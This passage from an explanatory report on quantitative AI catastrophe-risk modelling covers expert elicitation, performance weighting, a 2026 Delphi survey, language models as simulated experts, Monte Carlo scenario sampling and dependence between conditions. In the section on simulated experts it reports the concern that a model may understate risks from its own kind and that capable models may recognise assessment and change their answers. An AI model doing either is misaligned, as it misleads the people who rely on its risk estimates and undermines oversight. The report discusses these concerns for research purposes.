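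Medians cause another problem when a calculation has several steps. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 2%, and the chance of extinction given superintelligence at 1%, 10% and 50%, respectively. Multiplying the median answers gives 5%, but the experts' overall probabilities are 0.9%, 5% and 1%, with a median of 1%. Beard and colleagues warn of this inconsistency in surveys about superintelligence.

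A simulation can keep each expert's judgements together by picking one expert at random at the start of each run and taking every input from that person. Suppose a catastrophe needs two conditions, which both experts treat as independent. An optimist gives each condition a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. The optimist's runs end in catastrophe 1% of the time and the pessimist's 81%, which makes 41% overall. Averaging the inputs first would give each condition a 50% chance and catastrophe a 25% chance. The result is lower because averaging removes the link between the two judgements, where an expert who is worried about one condition tends to be worried about the other.

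Sampling this way also lets the analyst plot each expert's runs separately. Readers who see 1% and 81% side by side can tell that the experts disagree widely and ask why, whereas the single figure of 41% would hide the disagreement.

### Overconfidence and performance weights

An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. Most people's ranges are too narrow, which makes extreme outcomes look less likely in any simulation that uses them. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of basic training can make most people reliable at judging their own uncertainty, but that few researchers who estimate existential risks mention having been trained.

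Another approach is to measure calibration and give better experts more weight. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer "seed" questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For each question they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. An expert's weight is then:

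$$w = C \times I \ \text{ if } C \ge \alpha, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Here *C* is the calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected counts by at least as much as this one did. *I* is the information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions, then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

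The classical model is designed to penalise overconfidence heavily. With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a calibration score of 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed half the true values, has a score of 0.00014. Even if this expert's narrow ranges have three times the information score of the first expert's, the first expert gets about 1,500 times the weight.

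*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights did better than equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies Cooke and Goossens compared. However, they scored both methods on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and with the same formula. To test prediction, Eggstaff and colleagues later set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the others. In Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, Cooke presents their results from 62 studies as clear support for performance weights. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights improved on averaged medians by 65%, and equal weights by 46%. This suggests that most of the gain comes from combining full distributions and less from weighting, though much of the evidence comes from Cooke, who invented the method.

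*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that 10 seed questions are too few to distinguish well between experts, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) points out that Cooke's calibration score treats the seed questions as independent. If they all depend on the oil price, for example, a single surprise pushes every answer into the same bins and makes a perfectly calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of calibrated experts failed a test that should fail 5%. Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Seed questions about AI would probably be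 more dependent on each other than most, because benchmark scores, company revenues and spending on computer chips all depend on how fast AI is improving.

Beard and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody can test an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented catastrophes. An analyst could test an expert's predictions of near-term AI milestones, but skill at those has no established link to skill at judging long-term dangers. Beard and colleagues add that even "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, did much worse on questions more than a year ahead.

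Performance weights therefore seem most useful for inputs that resemble the seed questions, such as the number of cyberattacks next year. It is hard to justify giving one expert 1,500 times the weight of another on the probability of an AI takeover based on 20 answers about other topics.

### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected distributions directly, on a much larger scale than the 2022 survey. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all three.

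The experts judged 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI pursuing its own goals. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how bad the harm might be in the five years to 2030.

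"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. "Severe" covered harms of up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, which left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic:

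| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Catastrophic harm, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

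The order of these five means little, since their averages differ by only 0.05 points. With mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: the three with 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

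The study's experts also thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and that users and the public were most vulnerable. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. When all the experts could name their top three concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th in this list but 20th by severity, possibly because people judge risks differently outside their own field.

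The confidence intervals describe how much the panel's average would change with a different draw of similar experts, not how uncertain the risk is. An analyst who drew a simulation's probability of catastrophe from the range 16.9–26.4% would leave out nearly all the disagreement between individual experts, which was greatest for these extreme outcomes. It would be better to sample the individual answers, which are public. Sampling one expert per run would work for a single risk, but many experts didn't rate enough risks to supply inputs for a model that covers all 24.

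The top level also has no upper limit, so it covers both a loss of $100 billion and human extinction. The points can set how often a simulation draws "catastrophic", but the distribution of harm within that level has to come from another source. A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of annual world output, and an expert who adds up losses from many small frauds over five years could reach it without imagining any single disaster. A figure such as 21.5% is therefore less startling than it first looks.

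An analyst also cannot simply combine the 24 risks, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against merging them into one figure for this reason. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but overlapping categories don't meet that condition.

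The panel probably leans towards concern. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through referrals and an open self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 20% completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe, 68% were men, and only nine people worked at a leading AI company. The researchers chose specialists in AI risk over people with a record of accurate forecasts, and they acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave AI catastrophes a far lower chance, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those tournaments used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, so we can't tell who is right by comparing the two sets of numbers.

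### Language models as simulated experts

Panels like this are slow and expensive, and few people know both AI and, say, power grids or virology well. Some researchers therefore ask a large language model to play the experts. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* describes a complete example about Germany's energy transition. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played all five experts, in fields such as policy and infrastructure. The model was instructed to have the experts argue before they agreed on a score from -3 to +3 for how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the others. They also gave each score a confidence code from 1 to 5.

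The researchers turned each confidence code into a standard deviation, from 1.5 for the lowest confidence to 0.2 for the highest, and drew new scores around the agreed ones in every Monte Carlo run. Anyone can check how the panel reached a score by reading the transcript, which is more than 250,000 words long. But the conversion from codes to standard deviations is another assumption, like the rescaling of ratings. Five characters played by one model are also a poor substitute for five people. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their five scores is about as good as averaging the scores of 1.1 independent experts.

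Different language models could serve as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a test of Cooke's weights on several language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and helped most when some models were unreliable. When all the models were good, majority votes and equal weights did nearly as well. The test didn't cover risk estimates.

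Jackson and colleagues review the wider evidence and find promise in recent work where simulated experts' risk estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known values. Capstick and colleagues used a language model to produce input distributions for statistical models, and human experts could improve the distributions by adding knowledge in ordinary words. This method worked on well-defined tasks such as medical classification, but most questions about AI risk are much less clear. Selby and colleagues found that language models favoured situations common in their training data and that different models gave inconsistent answers. Quarks and colleagues got coherent and plausible estimates for cybersecurity, but nobody has shown that those estimates are accurate. A close correlation with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy if the experts disagree with one another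 or if the model learned its answers from their writings.

The most serious objection Jackson and colleagues raise is circularity, because a language model that estimates the danger of advanced AI is judging systems of its own kind. If a mistake by its developers leads such systems to underrate their own risks, the model's estimate would be too low. They add that more capable models may recognise when someone is assessing them and change their answers accordingly. This matters a great deal for questions about loss of control, but much less for questions such as how many power companies suffer a break-in each year. Policymakers may also trust a model's estimate less than a human expert's, even when it is equally accurate.

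Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, but want researchers to validate them and combine them with human oversight. Seed questions would be one way to test them, but the questions have to concern events after the language model's training data ends, because that data may contain the answers to earlier ones. Saeri and colleagues used AI with a human panel, showing their experts AI-generated summaries of one another's comments between rounds, next to the comments themselves.

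## Drawing combinations of conditions and scoring their impact

Once every condition has a probability, a computer can draw whole scenarios. This is still unusual in work on AI catastrophes, where researchers mostly express uncertainty by describing several scenarios in words, according to Jackson and colleagues. Touzet and colleagues use a standard definition from safety engineering, in which a risk consists of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each run of a simulation gives a scenario and its consequences, and the share of runs with that result gives the likelihood.

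### The algorithm

Suppose an analyst has a table of dimensions like the one in the 2022 survey, a probability for each condition, and a list of pairs of conditions that can't hold together. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Draw one condition from each dimension, according to the probabilities.
2. Compare the combination with the list of excluded pairs. If it contains one, discard it and go back to step 1.
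3. Draw an impact for each condition from that condition's input distribution.
4. Combine the impacts into one figure for harm.
5. Store the run, including its conditions, impacts and harm.
6. Repeat until there are enough runs, often 10,000 or more.

For step 1, the computer lays a dimension's conditions end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. With rescaled probabilities from the 2022 ratings, a slow transition covers 0 to 0.18, the two moderate transitions cover 0.18 to 0.76, and a fast takeoff covers 0.76 to 1. A random point at 0.83 therefore gives a fast takeoff.

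Step 2 changes the probabilities of the conditions that remain. Suppose the analyst rules out the combination of "low capability" (13.1%), in which AI barely improves, and a fast takeoff (23.9%). If the computer discards those draws, low capability occurs in 10.3% of the remaining runs and a fast takeoff in 21.5%. Redrawing only one condition gives different results. If the computer keeps low capability and redraws the transition, low capability stays at 13.1% and a fast takeoff falls to 20.8%. If it keeps the fast takeoff and redraws the capability, a fast takeoff stays at 23.9% and low capability falls to 10.0%.

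The right result depends on what the experts meant. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to evaluate each condition independently. But someone judging how likely a fast takeoff is has probably already allowed for the chance that AI barely improves. If so, discarding draws counts that chance twice, and the analyst should raise the starting probabilities until the accepted runs match the experts' figures.

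Step 3 needs a distribution of impacts, but the 2022 survey published only an average for each condition. In the 2026 Delphi study, experts spread points over five levels of harm, which is closer to what a simulation needs. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* describes a way to include rare disasters when there is no such data. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, the computer usually draws from a distribution fitted to older robots. With a small probability ε, it instead draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

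The analyst must choose both ε and the tail's shape, ξ. Far out in the tail, a loss ten times as large is about 100 times as rare if ξ is 0.5, but only about ten times as rare if ξ is 1. When ξ is 1, the mean is also infinite, so the average over the runs never converges, however many runs there are. The paper leaves both choices to expert judgement until enough incidents have happened to check them.

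### Six bad conditions at once

The calculation below uses the 2022 ratings to illustrate how often a severe combination would come up. It takes the condition with the highest impact rating from each of six dimensions. It is not a forecast, and Kilian and colleagues did not make this calculation.

| Condition | Rescaled probability | Impact rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.239 | 0.88 |
| Arms race | 0.310 | 0.86 |
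| Influence-seeking AI | 0.332 | 0.84 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.278 | 0.78 |
| Centralised diffusion (one company or programme has the technology) | 0.248 | 0.75 |
| Weak international governance | 0.324 | 0.73 |

If the conditions are independent, the probability that all six hold is their product:

$$0.239 \times 0.310 \times 0.332 \times 0.278 \times 0.248 \times 0.324 \approx 0.00055$$

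That is about 1 in 1,800, or five or six runs in 10,000.

Any particular combination of six conditions is rare. These six dimensions have 1,296 combinations, so if survey respondents had rated all the conditions as equally likely, each combination would have a chance of 1 in 1,296. Even the most probable combination has a chance of only about 1 in 430. The worst one, at 1 in 1,800, is only slightly less likely than average. Respondents gave fairly similar likelihood ratings to the conditions within each dimension, so the 1 in 1,800 figure depends at least as much on the number of dimensions as on their opinions about the danger.

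Small errors in the probabilities also multiply. If all six true probabilities are one and a half times as high as estimated, the chance of the combination is 1 in 160, and if the estimates are too high by the same factor, it is 1 in 20,700. The two other ways of rescaling ratings from the previous section both give about 1 in 3,100. Independence is also a strong assumption, since an arms race might well weaken international governance.

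### Rules for combining impacts

The rule in step 4 partly determines whether extreme cases appear at all. Kilian and colleagues averaged scores within pairs, and averaging across all 14 dimensions hides extremes even more. With the rescaled probabilities and independent draws, the mean score is 0.53, and 90% of runs score between about 0.44 and 0.61. The worst of the 15.1 million combinations scores 0.77, which is lower than the score for a fast takeoff alone.

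A run with all six bad conditions and average ratings in the other eight dimensions scores 0.63. About 1 run in 40 scores at least that high, but the six conditions occur together in only 1 run in 1,800, so an analyst examining these high-scoring runs would mostly find other combinations.

Scoring each run by its worst condition instead makes nearly every run look severe, because about 99.7% of runs include at least one condition with an impact rating of 0.70 or more.

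Other rules let conditions make each other worse. The next table counts how many of the six bad conditions hold in a run and applies three invented rules. Under the sum rule, each condition adds 10 units of harm. Under the multiplication rule, harm starts at 1 unit and each condition multiplies it by four. The threshold rule matches the sum rule until five conditions hold, when society can no longer cope and harm jumps to 1,000 units.

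| Bad conditions that hold | Share of runs | Sum | Multiplication | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 31.6% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 32.1% | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 30 | 64 | 30 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 40 | 256 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.83% | 50 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 0.055% | 60 | 4,096 | 1,000 |

The three rules score the same futures, but harm exceeds 50 units in 1 run in 1,800 under the sum rule, 1 in 113 under the threshold rule and nearly 1 in 4 under the multiplication rule.

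The size of the multiplier also affects how much of the harm comes from runs with many bad conditions. About 6% of runs have four or more. These runs account for 25% of all harm if each bad condition doubles the harm, 58% if each multiplies it by four, and 90% if each multiplies it by ten.

An analyst can also add an interaction term, which is extra harm that occurs only when particular conditions coincide. For example, a run might get 500 extra units if it has both a fast takeoff and an arms race, a combination that occurs in about 1 run in 13. Six conditions form 15 pairs, so experts could rate each pair directly. The whole 2022 table has 981 pairs, which is too many to rate this way, so the analyst would have to choose the pairs that seem most important.

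Where possible, the rule for scoring a combination should follow from how the harm comes about. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks with help from a language model. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 40%, 25% and 20%. Then 2% of attempts succeed, and if each success causes $10 million in damage, the yearly total is $20 million. If AI doubles all six numbers, the total rises 64-fold to $1.28 billion. The increase is this large because the factors in an attack multiply, and it isn't obvious that a rating for "weak governance" would multiply harm in the same way.

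Murray and colleagues also need rules for attacks with more than one route. Suppose a criminal could get into a network by tricking an employee, with a 30% chance of success, or through a software flaw, with a 20% chance. If the criminal can try both independently, an OR gate gives a 44% chance of getting in. If trying one route rules out the other, Murray and colleagues use a "CHOICE" gate, which gives a chance of at most 30% in this example. For instance, an attacker who steals data through a hidden internet channel may not also be able to use an insider with a USB stick, because of the risk of exposure. They don't account for routes they haven't thought of, which makes the model simpler but tends to understate the chance that an attack succeeds.

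All these rules also need a common unit. Money works for most cyberattacks, but a general model of AI risk has to compare very different harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, asking how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. An analyst who adds the two together assumes an answer, perhaps without realizing it. Keeping separate totals for deaths, money and political harm avoids this, but readers then have to weigh the totals themselves.

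### Reading the results

The simplest way to show the results is a histogram, which divides the range of harm into intervals and shows the number of runs in each as a bar. It shows typical outcomes well but extreme ones poorly. With intervals of 500 units, the first bar contains 99% of the runs under the multiplication rule, and the other bars are almost invisible.

An exceedance curve, which shows the share of runs that exceed each level of harm, is better for extreme outcomes. Under the multiplication rule, 6.1% of runs exceed 100 units of harm, 0.9% exceed 500 and 0.055% exceed 2,000. Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, call it the complementary cumulative distribution function and recommend it for showing small probabilities of large values.

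Regulators can set limits on such a curve. Helton and Davis describe the assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico. Under US rules, releases over 10,000 years must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a set limit and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that limit. The analysts drew 300 sets of values for 57 uncertain inputs and calculated an exceedance curve for each set. Each curve shows how much releases could vary by chance, and the spread between the curves shows how much the results depend on the analysts' uncertainty about the inputs.

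Financial analysts often summarise the tail with one of two numbers. Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the loss that 99% of runs do not exceed. Expected shortfall (ES) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of runs. For a loss *L* and a level α:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{\ell : \Pr(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \text{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u \, du$$

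Under the multiplication rule, value at risk is 256 units at both the 95% and the 99% level, because both percentiles fall among runs with four bad conditions. Expected shortfall rises from 426 units at the 95% level to 1,107 at the 99% level. If all six conditions together caused a million units of harm instead of 4,096, value at risk would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. Expected shortfall at the 99% level would rise to about 56,000.

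Expected shortfall is therefore the better measure for catastrophes, though it is harder to estimate. In this example, almost all of it comes from the five or six runs in 10,000 that have all six conditions. Another simulation of the same size could easily have two such runs, or ten, which would put expected shortfall between about 20,000 and 100,000.

In the six-condition example, each run is one possible future, so catastrophes appear in the results at their full size. Murray and colleagues' runs instead give average yearly harm, as the runs in the power-company example do. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion therefore adds $1 billion to a run's result, and no run shows the $100 billion loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when the distribution of harm has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

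### When a computer can check everything

The 2022 table is small enough that a computer can calculate the probability and harm of every combination and add up the results in seconds or minutes, with no random draws and therefore no sampling error. The six bad conditions appear together in 11,664 combinations, and the analyst could examine all of them instead of the five or six that 10,000 random runs would contain.

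With 25 dimensions of three conditions each, though, there are about 847 billion combinations, which would take a day to go through at ten million per second. With 30 dimensions, it would take about eight months.

Continuous inputs also require sampling. A loss between $1 million and $10 billion has too many possible values to list, and dividing the range into a few intervals loses detail in the tail.

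Uncertain probabilities are another reason to sample. Suppose the analyst thinks the six probabilities in the table should either all be multiplied by 1.5 or all be divided by 1.5, and considers the two cases equally likely. The combination then has a chance of about 1 in 317, because the case with higher probabilities contributes nearly all of the average. With only two sets of probabilities, the computer can enumerate the combinations for each. If every probability has its own input distribution, the computer can draw a set at random, enumerate the combinations for that set, and repeat.

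The number of combinations is largest when conditions change over time. A single dimension with four possible conditions has more than a trillion possible histories over 20 years. A common way to model these changes is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* uses states such as normal operation, partial failure, major failure and repair. Replacing an older system with AI might make partial failures rarer but make it possible to go straight from normal operation to major failure.

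Multiplying matrices gives the exact probability of each state in year 20. Sampling is usually necessary if harm depends on the whole history, for example if a takeoff is more dangerous after a ten-year arms race than after a one-year race.

Expert time is often scarcer than computing power. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack method into 560 possible scenarios. A computer could go through these instantly, but each scenario needs its own model, which can take specialists up to a month of part-time work. So the researchers chose a small set based on past attacks and plausibility, plus a few novel cases. They concede that this favours familiar scenarios over, say, an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. They think this may be justified over the next 12 months, when novel attacks are likely to be a small part of the risk, but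 it would be much harder to justify in a search for extreme cases.

### Latin hypercube sampling

Ordinary random draws tend to cluster. If an analyst divides an input's range into five equally likely intervals and draws five values, the values land in five different intervals only 4% of the time. Latin hypercube sampling always draws one value from each interval. Helton and Davis trace the method to criticism of how the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* handled uncertainty.

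In one example of the method, two inputs range from 0 to 10, and five equally likely intervals cover each range. The first input is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, so its intervals are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. The second has a triangular distribution with its peak at 8, so its intervals are 0–4, 4–5.7, 5.7–6.9, 6.9–8 and 8–10. The computer draws one value from each interval, then pairs the two sets of five values at random, using each value once. This makes five runs that cover the whole range of both inputs. With more inputs, the computer matches the additional sets of values in the same way.

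In *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000; first published in 1979) compared Latin hypercube sampling with ordinary random sampling on a computer model of a burst water pipe. The model had four uncertain inputs. They used 16 runs at a time and repeated the exercise 50 times. The estimate of average pressure varied about a quarter as much with Latin hypercube sampling as with ordinary sampling, which would have needed about 256 runs to do as well.

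McKay and colleagues proved that the method is never worse than ordinary sampling for estimating a mean if the output moves in only one direction as each input rises. AI risk may not meet that condition. For example, earlier AGI might be worse if safety is hard and better if safety is easy.

Helton and Davis describe a later result showing that, in large samples, Latin hypercube sampling removes the error from inputs acting separately but not the error from their interactions. For the six bad conditions, it therefore removes almost all the sampling error in average harm under the sum rule, but only about 27% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) under the multiplication rule.

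In 10,000 runs, Latin hypercube sampling makes a fast takeoff occur either 2,393 or 2,394 times, whereas ordinary sampling typically misses the expected number by about 43. But Latin hypercube sampling still pairs a fast takeoff with the other conditions at random, so it reduces the variance in the number of runs with all six conditions by less than 1%. It is therefore most useful when each run is slow, as in a large simulation of companies and governments, and the analyst is interested in typical outcomes. If each run only looks up ratings in a table, it is easier to do more runs.

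## When conditions depend on one another

The 1 in 1,800 chance of all six bad conditions occurring together assumes that they are independent, so that an arms race, for example, makes weak governance neither more nor less likely. This assumption is probably false. Conditions are dependent when they occur together more or less often than they would by chance, and dependence can change the probability of a rare combination more than errors in the separate probabilities can.

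### How far dependence can move the answer

The six conditions can't coincide more often than the rarest of them occurs. That is a fast takeoff, at 0.239, so the joint probability is at most 0.239. It reaches this level if every future with a fast takeoff also has the other five conditions. It can also be zero, for example if a fast takeoff and an arms race never occur together. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds:

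$$\max\left(0,\ p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\right) \ \le\ P(\text{all } n \text{ hold}) \ \le\ \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The independent figure of 0.00055 is near the bottom of this range, and the top is about 435 times higher.

Perfect coincidence is unrealistic, but a modest shared cause already has a large effect. Suppose that in a quarter of futures the great powers come to believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world. This hidden "race" factor doubles the probability of each of the six conditions. In the other three quarters of futures, each probability is two thirds of its usual value. The averages don't change, because ¼ × 2 + ¾ × ⅔ = 1, so an expert who was asked about the conditions one at a time would give the same six answers as before. If the conditions are otherwise independent, the joint probability is:

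$$0.00055 \times \left[\tfrac14 \times 2^6 + \tfrac34 \times \left(\tfrac23\right)^6\right] \approx 0.00055 \times 16.07 \approx 0.0088$$

That is 1 in 113, or 16 times the independent figure, and almost all of these cases occur in the race futures.

This would be hard to see from pairs of conditions alone. Any two of the six coincide only a third more often than they would if they were independent, and their correlations are between 0.11 and 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations this small, which many analysts would ignore, matter here because the same factor raises all six probabilities at once.

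The effect on harm depends on the scoring rule. Under the sum rule, average harm stays at 17 units, because a sum has the same average whether or not its parts move together. Under the multiplication rule, average harm rises from 42 to 113 units. Under the threshold rule, the chance of reaching 1,000 units rises from 0.9% to 5%.

Dependence can also make a combination rarer. If the race factor halved three of the six probabilities and doubled the other three, again with the averages unchanged, the joint probability would fall to about 1 in 3,000.

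A shared cause lowers the chance that *at least one* catastrophe happens. If the 18 risks suggested by the 2026 Delphi study each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. If they always coincide, it is 10%. With the race factor it is 78%, but the chance of five or more together rises to 7.5%, from 2.8% if the risks are independent. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in every case. Dependence concentrates them in fewer, worse futures, so a simulation that ignores it can overstate the chance of any catastrophe and understate the chance of many together.

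### Conditional probabilities

The most direct way to learn how conditions depend on one another is to ask experts how likely one is if another holds. They could give the probability of a fast takeoff, then of an arms race given a fast takeoff, then of influence-seeking AI given both, and so on. Multiplying the six answers gives the probability of all six conditions together without assuming independence. If the last five answers were all 50%, this joint probability would be 1 in 134.

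However, those six questions cover only one combination, and describing every combination of six yes-or-no conditions takes 63 probabilities. The later questions are also hard to answer, because few experts have an opinion about how likely weak governance is in a world that already has a fast takeoff, an arms race, influence-seeking AI, an early arrival date and centralised control.

Questions with a single "if" are more manageable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median experts'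 answers were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A simulation can use these answers by first drawing the speed of progress, then drawing whether a catastrophe occurs, using the probability for that speed. It also needs a probability for each speed. If rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, with nothing in between, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be 1.8%, and more than half of the catastrophes would follow rapid progress.

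The surveyed experts also expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. Conditions can therefore affect how bad an outcome is as well as whether it happens, and a simulation needs to model both effects.

An expert who imagines rapid progress may also imagine an arms race and governments that can't keep up. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The 5% may therefore already include some of the effect of weak governance, so a simulation that raised it again in runs with weak governance could count that effect twice. For the same reason, the fivefold difference doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth.

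### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis applies these single-"if" questions to every pair of events. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to a card game that he and Olaf Helmer designed for Kaiser Aluminum in the 1960s. Each card described a future event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card listed changes to the probabilities of other events.

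In 1968, Gordon and Hayward programmed the game on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had it play many times. It was already a Monte Carlo simulation of dependent conditions. In the later version that Gordon describes, a run works as follows:

1. Pick an event at random and draw a random number to decide whether it happens.
2. Adjust the odds of the other events, using one set of multipliers if it happened and another if it didn't.
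3. Continue until every event is decided.

The share of runs in which an event happens is its new probability. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has a 25% chance, which rises to 60% if a second event happens. Its odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, a multiplier of 4.5.

Experts' probability estimates can contradict each other, and the Fréchet bounds show when they do. If one event has a 50% chance and another 60%, both must happen in at least 10% of futures, and the chance of the first given the second must be between 17% and 83%. An expert who puts that chance at 10% has to revise at least one of the three estimates. Gordon considers what people learn from resolving such contradictions one of the method's main benefits.

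The simulation doesn't always reproduce what the experts said. Gordon works through an example about the chemical industry, in which declining returns on research have a 20% chance, or 40% if government intervention increases. When he makes the intervention certain and runs the simulation, the probability rises only to 29%, probably because the simulation processes events in random order. In about half the runs, it determines whether returns decline before it reaches the intervention, so it uses the original 20%, and the average of 20% and 40% is 30%. The other results fit the same explanation. If the experts meant 40%, the simulation produces only about half of the effect they described.

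In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) raised so many mathematical objections to the method that they advised against using it for quantitative work as it then stood. They still recommended it for promoting discussion and as a rough guide. They also suggested that bounds on the joint probability could replace the random draws. Bounds don't hide missing information, but for the six bad conditions they run from 0 to 0.239, which is too wide for most decisions.

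Cross-impact analysis takes a lot of work. Each pair of events needs two conditional judgements, because the effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A. Ten events therefore require 90 judgements, and 40 require 1,560. Gordon warns that people are likely to tire before finishing that many. The judgements cover only pairs of events, but he points out that important interactions may involve three or more.

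A newer variant, cross-impact balance analysis, replaces the probabilities with scores for how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the others. A combination is consistent if, in every dimension, the condition it includes gets the highest total score from the combination's other conditions. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* uses this method with 15 dimensions of three conditions each. That takes 1,890 scores, which helps explain the appeal of having a language model supply them. Converting the scores into the probability of a combination would take further assumptions. The method also identifies stable combinations and doesn't explicitly model abrupt breaks, an acknowledged limitation that matters when studying sudden catastrophes.

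### Bayesian networks

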